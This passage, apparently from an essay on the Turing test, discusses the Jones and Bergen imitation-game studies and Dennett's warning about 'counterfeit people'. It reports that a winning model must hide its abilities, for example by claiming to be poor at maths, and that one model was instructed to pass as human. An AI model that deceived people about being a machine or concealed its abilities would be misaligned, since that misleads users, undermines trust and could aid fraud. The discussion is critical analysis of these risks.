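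But this kind of questioning works better without a hidden human. A machine that explained a new theorem to the interrogator would lose the imitation game, and a machine playing to win would say that it was never any good at maths. One of the models in the two-party games of 2024 had instructions to that effect. To pass for an ordinary person, a machine must now hide the abilities that an examiner would most want to see, which no machine had fifty years ago.

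The imitation game gives evidence of a skill that proofs and olympiad medals do not demonstrate. To pass for a person, a model has to anticipate what a stranger expects of people and adjust what it says as the stranger becomes suspicious. Jones and Bergen also point out that most benchmarks are fixed and narrow, so a model may do well because it saw similar questions in training, whereas interrogators can always ask something new and pursue a weakness when they find it.

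The ability to pass for human has practical consequences whether or not it amounts to thought. Dennett, who defended the Turing test for decades, warned in 2023 against "counterfeit people", machines that pass for human without being identified as machines. Jones and Bergen use the same phrase and fear that such machines could devalue real conversation as forged notes devalue money. A fraudster could use a machine that understands nothing if it can pass for human for a few minutes with someone who isn't expecting a machine. The interrogators in San Diego were expecting one, and most of them still judged the model to be the human when it had its persona.
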